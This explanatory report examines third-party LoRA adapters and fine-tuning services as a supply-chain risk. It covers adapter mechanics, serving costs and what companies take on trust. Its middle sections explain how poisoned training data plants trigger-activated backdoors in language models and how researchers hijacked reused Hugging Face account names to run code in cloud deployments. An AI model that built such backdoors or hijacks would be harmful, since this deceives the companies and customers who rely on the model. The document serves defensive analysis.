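# Third-party adapters and fine-tuning services as a supply-chain risk for AI systems

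## What are adapters and fine-tuning services?

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a large AI model behaves when the two run together. A company that wants a model to draft insurance letters can train an adapter itself or download one that a stranger has published on a model hub (a public site where anyone can upload models). It can also pay a fine-tuning service to produce a customised model from examples the company supplies. With a downloaded adapter or a paid service, the company runs weights from training it did not observe. The file that holds them can run code on the machine that loads it, or the weights themselves can make the model behave in ways its user never asked for.

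### Weight matrices and fine-tuning

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through dozens of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplying the vector by large grids of numbers, called weight matrices. If W is one of these matrices and x is the incoming vector, the layer computes h = Wx.

Developers create a base model through pre-training, which adjusts the model's weights step by step until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples and changes each weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. The ΔW matrices contain everything the model gains from fine-tuning.

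Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customised version is as big as the original. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues, then at Microsoft, calculated that one copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, takes 350 GB, and a hundred customised copies take 35 TB. They proposed a method that needs less storage, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which has become the most common way to make an adapter.

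### How LoRA works

LoRA leaves W alone and stores the change as the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)·BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is usually far smaller than d or k.

In a rank-1 adapter, A is a single row of numbers, and multiplying it by the input gives one number that measures how strongly a particular pattern is present. B is a single column, which adds a fixed direction to the output in proportion to that number. A rank-16 adapter has sixteen such pairs for each matrix it adapts. Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros before training, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. Training then changes A and B while W stays frozen.

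A low-rank update can be stored in much less space than the full matrix. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 update needs a B of 4,096 × 16 and an A of 16 × 4,096, which hold 65,536 numbers each and 131,072 together, or 0.78% as many as W. At two bytes per number, the update takes about 260 KB, compared with 34 MB for W. The update's size is proportional to its rank, so B and A would together hold as many numbers as W at rank 2,048.

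On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and adapted only two of the matrices in each layer. That cut the file from 350 GB to 35 MB, so a hundred adapters plus one shared base model came to about 354 GB. Some adapters are larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, an adapter on all layers has about 3 million weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines.

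An adapter's small size limits how much it can store. The Thinking Machines researchers trained adapters at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared them with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters learned at the same pace at first but then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner they did. On the small and medium datasets typical of customisation, LoRA with enough rank matched full fine-tuning throughout. Some tasks need very little capacity. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to turn plain questions into database queries, rank 1 gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%. They did not expect such low ranks to be enough for every task, and named a task in a language absent from pre-training as a likely exception.

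However, LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach equal scores with different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) breaks the trained matrices down into their component directions and finds that the two methods structure them very differently.

The other number in the formula, α, sets how strongly the update counts. During training it acts much like the learning rate, the size of each training step, and dividing by r lets people change the rank without retuning everything else. Thinking Machines used α = 32 throughout, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests about twice the rank. After training, the standard loading software reads α from a text file and multiplies the update by it, so changing α from 16 to 32 in that file doubles the adapter's effect on every matrix without changing any trained weights.

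### What an adapter repository holds

Hugging Face, the company behind the best-known model hub, also maintains PEFT, a widely used library for making and loading adapters. Hugging Face's *Quicktour* of the library shows a typical case, an adapter of 6.3 MB for a base model of about 700 MB. A repository on the hub usually contains:

- The weights, in a file named adapter_model.safetensors or, in the older format, adapter_model.bin. These are the A and B matrices for each layer the adapter touches. The author can also choose to retrain some layers in full and include them, so an "adapter" may contain more than thin matrices.
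- A configuration file, adapter_config.json, with the type of adapter, the rank, α, the layers to modify and normally the name of the base model.
- A model card, README.md, in which the author describes the adapter. The loading software does not need it.
- Sometimes further files, such as settings for splitting text into tokens, a chat template, or Python code.

According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide, the loading software finds the base model's name in the adapter's configuration file, loads that model and then adds the adapter. A developer who enters only the adapter's name can therefore end up also downloading a base model that the adapter's author chose. The file has a field for the base model's exact version, but this field is empty in the sample files in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, so they don't record which version the author used for training.

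Whether loading a weights file can run code depends on the file's format. The .bin files use pickle, Python's general-purpose way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and attackers can include instructions that call arbitrary functions. Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to prevent this, and its files contain nothing to execute. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, each file has a short header describing the arrays of numbers, followed by the raw numbers. PEFT saves in this format by default but still accepts .bin files.

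That protection covers only the loading step. A safetensors file can still contain weights that make a model misbehave, because they are numbers like any other weights.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. A single GGUF file holds a model's weights, usually compressed, and the settings needed to run them. It often also contains a chat template, a short piece of templating code that joins the system's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the single text the model receives as input. Editing the template changes the model's input without changing its weights.

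### Loading beside the base model, or merging

One way to use an adapter is to keep it separate from the base model. The software computes Wx and (α/r)·BAx, then adds the results. The base model stays unchanged, and the operator can switch the adapter off or swap in another one. Serving engines, the programs that load models and answer requests, can keep many adapters on one base model this way, which accounts for much of the cost saving.

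The operator can instead merge the adapter into the model by adding ΔW to W once, saving the result and discarding the separate adapter. Merging is attractive because the resulting LoRA model runs exactly as fast as an ordinary fine-tuned one. Earlier adapter designs inserted extra layers that the computer had to work through in sequence, and Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20 to 30% when such a model handled one short request at a time.

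After merging, the operator can no longer tell the adapter's weights from the base model's. The merged file is as large as the base model, and Hugging Face warns that users can no longer disable the adapter or unmerge it. Hu and colleagues describe recovering W by subtracting BA, but this requires A and B, which someone who downloads a merged model from a stranger doesn't have. That person could instead subtract the original base model and examine the difference, provided the publisher named the right base and changed nothing else.

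### Two forms of fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service takes a customer's examples and does the training on its own machines. Services differ in what they hand back.

Some fine-tuning services return weights to the customer. AWS documents a LoRA option that outputs only the adapter, which the customer must then load with the base model or merge into it. A customer who has the file can copy it, keep a fingerprint of it, run it offline and test it for as long as they like.

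Other services return only an endpoint, an address where the customer's software sends prompts and receives answers. OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning works this way. The provider keeps the weights, so the customer can study the tuned model only by sending it prompts and depends on the provider to keep it running. OpenAI is now winding down this product, which it closed to new customers on 7 May 2026, and will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Models that customers have already tuned will work until OpenAI retires their base models. Several older tuned models, including versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, will stop working on 23 October 2026.

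The closure affects one provider. According to the software vendor Tessl, Google still offers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Amazon does the same for Anthropic's Claude.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

Suppose a company fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 1,000 questions and answers, and a prankster with access to the dataset adds 20 more. Each added question contains the phrase "blue teapot", and each added answer ends by recommending lemon cake. After training, the assistant recommends lemon cake when a question mentions a blue teapot and answers other questions normally.

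Adding the 20 examples is called poisoning, which means putting chosen examples into the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The lemon cake habit is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition, called the trigger. The trigger here is an odd phrase, but it could also be a topic, such as baking for children.

To measure how well a backdoor works, researchers feed the model inputs that contain the trigger and count how often the behaviour appears. If the assistant recommends lemon cake on 190 of 200 blue-teapot questions, the attack success rate is 95%. That rate does not measure how the model behaves on other inputs, which matters just as much to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. *The Philosopher's Stone*, a 2025 paper on malicious adapters by Dong, Xue and colleagues, therefore requires the compromised model to give the attacker's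 output on triggered inputs and to behave about the same as a clean model on clean inputs.

Papers define "poisoning" differently. Dong and colleagues reserve it for attacks in which the whole prompt is a fixed text, and use "backdoor" when the attacker inserts a trigger into an otherwise normal prompt. The broader sense of poisoning, any tampering with training data, is more useful for fine-tuning services, where the customer supplies the data. It matters less for a downloaded adapter, because an attacker who trains the adapter controls the whole training run and doesn't need to hide tampered data from anyone.

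### What a model adds to the supply chain

A software supply chain consists of everything from outside that goes into a program before it reaches the user, and the people and systems that deliver it. It includes libraries written by others, the tools that build the program, the sites that host packages, and the servers that send out updates. Attackers target the supply chain because one tampered component can reach every organisation that installs it.

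An AI product has all of these links and some of its own. For example, a company might use a model from a hub to answer customer email. One laboratory trained the base model on text from millions of sources. A stranger trained an adapter for it, perhaps on a dataset somebody else had collected. A third person merged the two, compressed the result into a GGUF file and uploaded it with their own chat template. The hub stored the file, and a serving engine built from dozens of libraries loaded it. Any of these parties could have introduced a fault, on purpose or by accident, and the company may never have heard of most of them.

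Some of these links carry code, and the usual methods of software security apply to them. A programmer who distrusts a library can read its source to see what it does. The weights have no such source, so a person could print all 131,072 numbers in the file from the worked example and still not know what the model will do when a customer mentions a blue teapot.

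## Why do companies deploy adapters they did not train?

Companies run weights they can't interpret because adapters are cheap to serve, can shorten response times, and can improve a model at a particular task. These savings in cost and time don't depend on who trained the adapter, so a company would choose a third party's adapter over its own only if that adapter offered something the company could not easily get by training one itself.

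### Many adapters on one base model

A serving engine loads the base model into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and keeps it there. Each request specifies an adapter, and if that adapter isn't on the GPU, the engine copies it from ordinary memory or disk. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker launches Multi-Adapter Model Inference* (2024), the company's hosting service does this in milliseconds and can serve hundreds of adapters from one endpoint.

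The engine then batches requests from many users. At each weight matrix, it multiplies all their vectors by W in one operation, since W is the same for everyone, and then adds the contribution of each request's own adapter. The same batch can therefore include a request for an insurance letter and a request for a recipe, each using a different adapter.

Suppose a company has 40 customised versions of a model with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, one copy of the model takes 16 GB. A rank-16 adapter for it takes about 84 MB.

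- 40 separate models: 40 × 16 GB = 640 GB
- One shared base model and 40 adapters: 16 GB + 40 × 0.084 GB ≈ 19.4 GB

The separate models would fill eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while the shared version fits on one.

The 84 MB figure assumes a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B with an adapter on every large matrix in every layer, which comes to about 42 million adapter weights at two bytes each. The calculation also assumes that all 40 versions use the same base model and that the weights are uncompressed. It leaves out request caches, the memory where the engine keeps intermediate results for each conversation. On this model, the caches take roughly 0.13 GB per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a busy server needs much more than 19.4 GB. For the same traffic, the caches take about the same space in both set-ups.

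Adapters for very large models take up a lot of space themselves. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a 200-billion-weight model that takes 200 GB when compressed to one byte per weight. Each adapter is about 1% of the model's size, or 2 GB. Five hundred adapters therefore take 1 TB, which is too much to keep on every server but far less than the 100 TB that five hundred separate models would take.

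Sharing also reduces the number of GPUs that sit idle. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed "Company X", which had more than a thousand adapters in production. On one of its popular base models, the five busiest adapters received over 70% of the requests, and each of the others received far less than 1%. If each of those less-used adapters had a dedicated GPU, it would sit idle most of the time. Usage was also uneven at Alibaba's commercial image-generation service in late 2024. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports 874 adapters in 24 days of the service's records, with the median adapter appearing only five times.

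Software for serving many adapters on one base model has improved quickly. In *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (February 2026), Maddix Robinson, Saupe and colleagues at AWS described their work on serving many adapters on mixture-of-experts models with vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In the team's first version, users waited ten times as long for the first token as with the plain base model, because the software recompiled part of its code for every new prompt length. After the team fixed this and rewrote the adapter calculations, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B produced 454% more tokens per second, and the wait for the first token fell by 87%.

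These figures come from the developers' own test with eight rank-32 adapters, which compared the new code with their earlier code. They don't measure how much a company saves by sharing a base model instead of running separate ones. The same post only illustrates that saving, with the example that five customers who each use 10% of a GPU could share one instead of paying for five.

Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, charges the same for hundreds of adapters as for the base model alone. That price was $0.20 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B when it announced the offer. Fireworks also reports that Cresta, which sells AI tools to call centres, runs thousands of adapters on one cluster at a hundredth of the cost of its earlier GPT-4 set-up. Much of that saving could come from replacing GPT-4 with a cheaper open-weight model, but Fireworks gives no breakdown.

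### Merged adapters, unmerged adapters and small models

An adapter that stays separate from the base model adds work to every request. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, a rank-16 adapter adds only 0.78% more arithmetic. The delay can be much larger because standard GPU routines are designed for roughly square matrices and perform poorly on thin ones, as Maddix Robinson and colleagues explain.

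*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay on batches of 256 requests. The table gives the time each model took to produce the next token for the whole batch.

| Base model | 8 different adapters | 128 different adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion weights) | 21.91 ms | 48.82 ms |
| Mistral-7B (7 billion weights) | 35.72 ms | 80.04 ms |

The number of requests didn't change, so the slowdown came from the variety of adapters. For each adapter, vLLM reserves enough GPU work for the entire batch, even if only ten requests use that adapter. When Li and colleagues sized the work to the busiest adapter instead, the time spent on 128 adapters fell by about 28%.

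One customer's adapter can also slow down another's. Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter from the same copy of Llama 7B. For the rank-8 requests, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token (the wait that only the slowest 5% exceed) was 84% longer than on a server handling only rank-8 requests. The serving software sizes its calculations to the largest rank in the batch, which slows requests for smaller adapters.

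Zhang and colleagues found that the first adapter on a request to Alibaba's image service added 66.1% to the processing time, and further adapters added less. That figure comes from logs of real requests rather than a controlled test, so some of the increase may reflect other differences between requests with and without adapters.

Merging avoids these delays, and a merged model also runs on serving software that doesn't support adapters. But 40 merged models would take 640 GB again. Merging therefore suits an adapter with enough traffic to keep its own GPUs busy. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest it for Company X's top five, and Fireworks AI offers it to high-volume customers.

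A company can also save time by tuning a small model for one job instead of using a large general model. A small model produces each token faster because it has fewer weights to process. In the tests by Li and colleagues with eight adapters, a 300-token reply would take about 6.6 seconds on the 3-billion-weight model and 10.7 seconds on the 7-billion-weight one. However, the smaller model with 128 adapters was slower than the larger model with eight, so serving many adapters on one server can cancel out the benefit. The tuned model must also do the job well enough, which depends on the task.

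### What an adapter adds to a model's abilities

General models often lack a company's private knowledge, its specialist vocabulary or the exact output format its other software expects. Fine-tuning can supply some of this. In a 2025 report for businesses, OpenAI compared a general GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit (recounted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

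An adapter that a company did not train was tailored to someone else's needs. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, tested how useful such adapters are. They collected user-uploaded adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct from Hugging Face, dropped those with missing licences, unsuitable formats or broken weights, and kept 958. They then tried the adapters on 62 language tasks, using 100 examples of each task to adjust how strongly different parts of the adapter affected the model.

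On several tasks, the best downloaded adapters beat the base model by more than 5% in relative terms. But Liu and colleagues trained a new adapter for each task on the same 100 examples, and few of the downloaded adapters did meaningfully better than that. Merging downloaded adapters with the new one added little, and adapters filled with random numbers worked about as well in the merge. Merging brought real gains when the pool contained adapters for closely related tasks, but the researchers had to train that pool themselves.

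Many public adapters may not work at all on the model a company wants to use. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked whether each adapter in a random sample of 80 named exactly the right base model and changed that model's weights by more than a negligible amount. Six met both conditions. Some of the other 74 may work properly on a different base model. But among the adapters that Aharon and colleagues had selected for Llama 3.1, one described as a coding adapter changed the model too little to have any practical effect, and another had been trained on the older Llama 3.

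They also ran working adapters one at a time on standard benchmarks. They counted one of the six adapter-benchmark pairings as a clear improvement. In that pairing, a mathematics adapter gained one percentage point on 500 problems, or about five more correct answers. In three others, the adapter made the model worse.

A company with a hundred good examples of its task therefore has little reason to expect better results from someone else's adapter than from its own. Downloading still makes sense for a company that has no examples or no staff to train a model, or that finds an adapter made for almost exactly its task. These tests cover only language tasks on fairly small models. An image adapter that reproduces a particular drawing style may be harder to replace.

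### OpenAI's exit from self-serve fine-tuning

Some companies may soon have to decide again where to get their tuned models, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI reported in 2024 that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. It began winding the service down in May 2026. On 2 July 2026, it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will accept no new jobs after 6 January 2027.

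OpenAI recommends replacing the older tuned models that stop working on 23 October 2026 with general models that have no customer tuning. For example, it recommends GPT-5.4 mini in place of a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5 in place of a tuned GPT-4.

OpenAI's explanation is that customers need fine-tuning less than they did. In an email to developers that Sawers quotes, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats" and that prompting is now cheaper and faster. If a general model can produce the right format from a written instruction, a customer no longer needs to train that format into the weights.

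Others in the industry see the same change. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, argued in a LinkedIn post cited by Sawers that fine-tuning works but costs too much and takes too long compared with building good prompts, tools and quality checks around a leading general model. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, thinks a few firms with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while most developers now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model without changing its weights. Sawers wrote his article for Tessl. Both Tessl and Arize sell products for this second kind of work, so they have an interest in this account.

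In the developer-forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one user complained that the closure hurt the main appeal of OpenAI's services and guessed that the company wanted to save money.

The closure could push some companies towards open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the adapters made for them, though no usage data yet confirms this inference. OpenAI keeps the weights of its tuned models, so a customer who leaves has to train again elsewhere or start from weights that somebody else has trained. The customer could also move to the tuning services that Google and Amazon still offer, or switch to a general model as OpenAI recommends, without using a third-party adapter.

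Hugging Face's figures show no obvious rush so far. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, cites the hub's summer 2026 report, which counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Users added about 180 to 210 more each day throughout the first seven months of 2026, both before and after OpenAI's announcement. But the count includes other kinds of derived model besides adapters, and it's too early to expect much change because OpenAI's active customers can still train until January.

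### Who trained the adapters that companies run?

A company that trains an adapter on its own machines knows what data went into it and who ran the training. If it buys one from a supplier, it has a contract and someone to ask, but if it downloads one from a stranger, it may have only a username and a short description. Counts of adapters in use often combine all three cases.

The adapters at Company X seem to come mostly from business relationships. Jaiswal and colleagues report that its models are tuned on customer data and must stay within certain regions because of rules about where that data can go. A stranger's public adapter would not have been tuned on that data. This is the best recent evidence from production, but it covers only one company, and the researchers were studying server load rather than where the adapters came from.

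One supplier, Cresta, adapts its software to each call-centre client, so the client's staff rely on an adapter they didn't train and probably never see. A supplier could also build its product from a public adapter, and its clients would then run a stranger's weights without knowing it.

Zhang and colleagues found that 22.3% of the Alibaba processing records involved at least one adapter, so adapters were a routine part of a commercial service. But the records identify each adapter only by an anonymised number, which doesn't reveal whether Alibaba, a customer or a stranger trained it. Hosting companies may not know either. Fireworks AI, for example, lets customers upload adapters trained with any tool on any platform.

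Public hubs show how many adapters are available, but not how many companies run them. Liu and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counted more than 2 million public models of all kinds. It found that about half had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

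Even a high download count is weak evidence that companies use a model. Hugging Face records a download for any web request to a model's files, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. A test server that fetches the same adapter every night would add hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copied it once and served it to a million customers would add one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces which of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face derive from which others, but this doesn't show who deployed them.

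We found no reliable figure for the share of companies that run strangers' adapters in production. An industry survey may contain one, and cloud providers could estimate it by comparing the adapters on their servers with the files on public hubs. The size of the risk depends heavily on this share. If 1% of 10,000 business deployments used adapters trained by strangers, a poisoned file on a hub could directly reach at most 100 of them, compared with 3,000 if the share were 30%.

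## What does a company take on trust when it downloads an adapter?

Suppose a developer at an insurance company wants a model to write claim letters in plain English. She searches Hugging Face and finds an adapter called PlainClaims/letters-lora (an invented name). She copies the name into her code, and the loading software downloads the adapter, fetches the base model and runs the two together. A colleague later converts the result to another format for the company's servers. By the time a customer receives a letter, the company has assumed that:

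1. The account belongs to whoever it appears to belong to.
2. The name still leads to the same owner.
3. The description is true.
4. The training data was clean.
5. The stated base model is the real one.
6. Popularity means that other people have checked the adapter.
7. Conversion to another format changed nothing important.
8. Today's file is the same as yesterday's.

The last of these is easy to check because a computer can compare two files exactly, but the fourth is nearly impossible to check from outside.

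### The account behind the name

A model's name on Hugging Face has two parts, the author's account and the model. No two accounts can have the same name, so the developer knows that everything under PlainClaims comes from one account, but she doesn't know who runs it. A stranger could register the name of a real insurer that has no account yet, or a name that differs from a famous one by one letter.

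If an adapter's publisher is a large organisation, the company can look for the hub's verification mark or a link from the organisation's own website, but if the publisher is an individual, it may find only a list of earlier uploads.

A file can also come from the right account without the owner's knowledge. Developers often upload with scripts that log in using an access token, a long string that works like a password. If a developer accidentally leaves a token in public code and the token allows uploads, anyone who copies it can upload files under that developer's name, and the page would look the same as before.

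### Reuse of abandoned account names

A name can also pass to a new owner. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then create a model with the same name as an old one, and any program that requests the old model by name receives the new one. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how attackers could exploit this.

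How the original owner left affects what the user notices. If the owner deleted the account, requests for the model fail until somebody takes over the name, so a company that downloads the model regularly has a chance to notice.

When an owner transfers a model to another account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working without changes. If the owner later deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload a model under the old name, which ends the redirect. The same line of code then loads the attacker's model, with no interruption to alert the user.

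Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud catalogues that offer models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, they found several models that Google had marked as verified for deployment but whose authors' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their server. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, which was isolated and had limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

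The attack also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers obtained the same permissions as the endpoint. Those permissions would give a real attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed their code from the hub after each demonstration.

They found reusable names in two other places:

- Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, offered several vulnerable models in its catalogue.
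- Thousands of projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site, referred to vulnerable names. Some of these projects were well known.

Google partly fixed the problem after Saraf and Balassiano reported it in February 2025. It began scanning Vertex AI's catalogue daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment, but a daily scan could still miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face. In their September 2025 account, they described no fix by either company and warned that the risk remained, though both companies may have changed their systems since.

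These were demonstrations with full models, and Saraf and Balassiano don't report any criminal use of the method. Adapters on Hugging Face have the same two-part names, so the method should work on them too. Adapters may also be exposed in a second way, because an adapter's configuration file identifies its base model by name. If the base model's author deletes their account, an attacker could take over that name and supply a different base model to everyone who loads the adapter, without changing the adapter.

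### Descriptions and licences

Laufer and colleagues found model cards for only 67% of the models they studied. Half of those cards had fewer than about 240 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. Cards tend to get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text as people make successive modifications to a model. An adapter comes at the end of such a chain of modifications, so it may have one of the thinner cards.

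Publishers usually have ordinary reasons for leaving out information about their models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in projects on GitHub. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document more than 80% of their models. The most common obstacle was lack of time, and far fewer publishers cited commercial secrecy.

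Publishers also don't always put information where users expect it. About two thirds of publishers put their training settings in the README file, while 42% of users expected them in a separate configuration file. The survey found significant differences of this kind for 16 of the 20 types of information it covered.

These results come from a small group, about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users whom the researchers invited, and people who care about documentation may have been more willing to answer. The questions also covered language models in general, so results for adapters could differ.

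The insurance developer can test some claims in an adapter's description. If the description promises plain English, she can generate a hundred letters and read them. Users have reason to check, since 42% of those surveyed listed performance that falls short of the publisher's claims among their top three concerns. But reading ordinary letters is unlikely to reveal a behaviour that appears only when a letter mentions a particular topic.

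Companies also rely on the licence named in the description. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three licences that allow almost any use. Those licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 3.2% of the models contained both, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same study. If the publisher left out the notice, a company that ships the model may be unable to meet the licence's conditions.

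An adapter's licence label can also be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that derived models tend to have more permissive licences than the models they came from, sometimes contrary to the original terms. A company should therefore read the base model's licence as well as the adapter's.

### The training data

Publishers disclose even less about their data. Jewitt and colleagues started with records of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, collected on 8 August 2025. Only 136,890 (7.1%) named any training dataset in their metadata, the structured labels that software can read. Some of the others may describe their data in the text of the model card, which this count would miss.

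A dataset's name may not be enough to find the data either. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 different dataset references among the models they examined more closely and could not match 19% of them to datasets on the hub.

Even if the card correctly names a dataset, the training data may not have been clean. A publisher could add the 20 blue-teapot examples to a respected public dataset of cooking questions, then name only that dataset on the card. A downloader who checked the named dataset would find only harmless questions.

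A company could try to check the publisher's account of how an adapter was trained by repeating the training and comparing the results. It would need the exact data, settings, software versions and random seeds that the publisher used. Small differences in any of these produce different weights, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the publisher had lied.

### The stated base model

In the same records, publishers declared a base model for 29.6% of models. A missing declaration doesn't show that a publisher hid a model's origins, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to declare. That 29.6% covers models of every kind, and the rate is probably higher for adapters, since their configuration files normally name a base model.

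That name can still be wrong. The software requires matching matrix sizes when it adds an adapter to a base model, but the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same shape, so an adapter trained on one will load on the other without an error message. Aharon and colleagues found such a mismatch in one public adapter. A mismatch may make the letters only slightly worse, and the insurer could easily blame that on the adapter's quality.

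Few people check the weights themselves. Ajibode and colleagues asked respondents how they verify which base model they are working with and let them choose several methods.

| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the hub, such as tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic papers | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

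The most common method relies on labels that the publisher wrote, so it repeats the claim that the user wants to verify.

Companies that use separate adapters can partly solve this problem. The insurer can download the base model directly from its developer and load the adapter on that copy, ignoring the name in the configuration file. It then knows which base model it is running, but not which one the adapter's author used for training.

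The problem grows when the stated base model is itself a modified version of another model. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 models derived from IBM's Granite 3.1, in a family tree spanning five generations. Someone who downloads a model from the last generation depends on the work of every uploader between it and IBM. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had been able to trace a model beyond its immediate parent.

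### Popularity as a substitute for checking

A high number of likes or downloads may reassure the developer, but only 7.7% of the models in the records that Jewitt and colleagues collected had even one like. Attackers can also fake download counts.

A popular model may still have obvious faults, because each user can assume that someone else has checked it. The text-search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 3,737 likes and appeared in 907 of the applications that Jewitt and colleagues studied. Its repository lacked the full licence text, which anyone could have noticed from the list of files.

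An adapter's popularity is better evidence that it works than that it is safe. Its first hundred users would complain if it produced gibberish, but ten thousand users might never trigger misbehavior that occurs only when a prompt contains a rare phrase known to the attacker.

In the survey, only 8.3% of users called likes and similar signals critical to their choice, and 13.9% said the same of download figures. Popularity may still influence users more than they realise, because Hugging Face uses a trending score to rank models on its website, which can affect which models people see before they start comparing them.

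### Conversion and later changes

Converting an adapter from the older .bin format to safetensors should copy every weight exactly, and a company can confirm this by loading both files and comparing the weights. Conversion to GGUF is harder to check because it often compresses the model by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. The new weights then differ from the old ones even if no one has tampered with them. The converted file may also contain a chat template that was not in the original repository.

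Someone other than the original author often compresses a model. Of the 18 models derived directly from Granite 3.1, 13 were compressed versions. A company that downloads one has to trust both IBM and whoever compressed it.

A file's fingerprint can't confirm that a converted adapter is faithful to the original. A fingerprint is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one number gives a completely different string. Matching fingerprints can confirm that two copies of a file are identical, but any conversion, faithful or not, changes the fingerprint. The company can avoid this problem by converting the original itself with software it trusts.

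An attacker may also be able to replace an adapter on its way to the company's servers. On Vertex AI, a customer's software first uploads the model to a storage area called a bucket, and Google's systems later load it from there. Bucket names are unique across all of Google's cloud, so an attacker who guesses a name can try to register it before the customer does. Unit 42 described in June 2026 how attackers could use this to hijack model uploads. The insurer could then choose a legitimate adapter, check it carefully and still run something else.

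Finally, the publisher can replace the adapter after the company has tested it. A Hugging Face repository keeps a history of versions, but a program that downloads a model by name alone gets the latest one. If the insurer tests the adapter on Monday and a new server downloads it on Thursday, the server may get a different version. The developer can prevent this by specifying an exact version, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend, or by keeping her own copy.

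### Why adapters receive less scrutiny than full models

All these assumptions apply to full models too, but people may be less careful with adapters. *LoRATK*, a study of backdoors in shared adapters, argues that users are more willing to try an adapter than a full model when no trusted organisation has endorsed either.

A developer has little reason to investigate an adapter's author before a test that takes a minute. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, the 84 MB adapter from the earlier example downloads in about seven seconds, while the 16 GB base model takes about 21 minutes. A developer who already has the base model running can try ten adapters in a morning and remove each one when she has finished.

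A company may also trust an adapter because a well-known laboratory trained the base model. The laboratory's safety tests covered only its own weights, but every answer also passes through the adapter's. A company can overlook this when the adapter makes up only 1% of the weights and looks like a minor setting.

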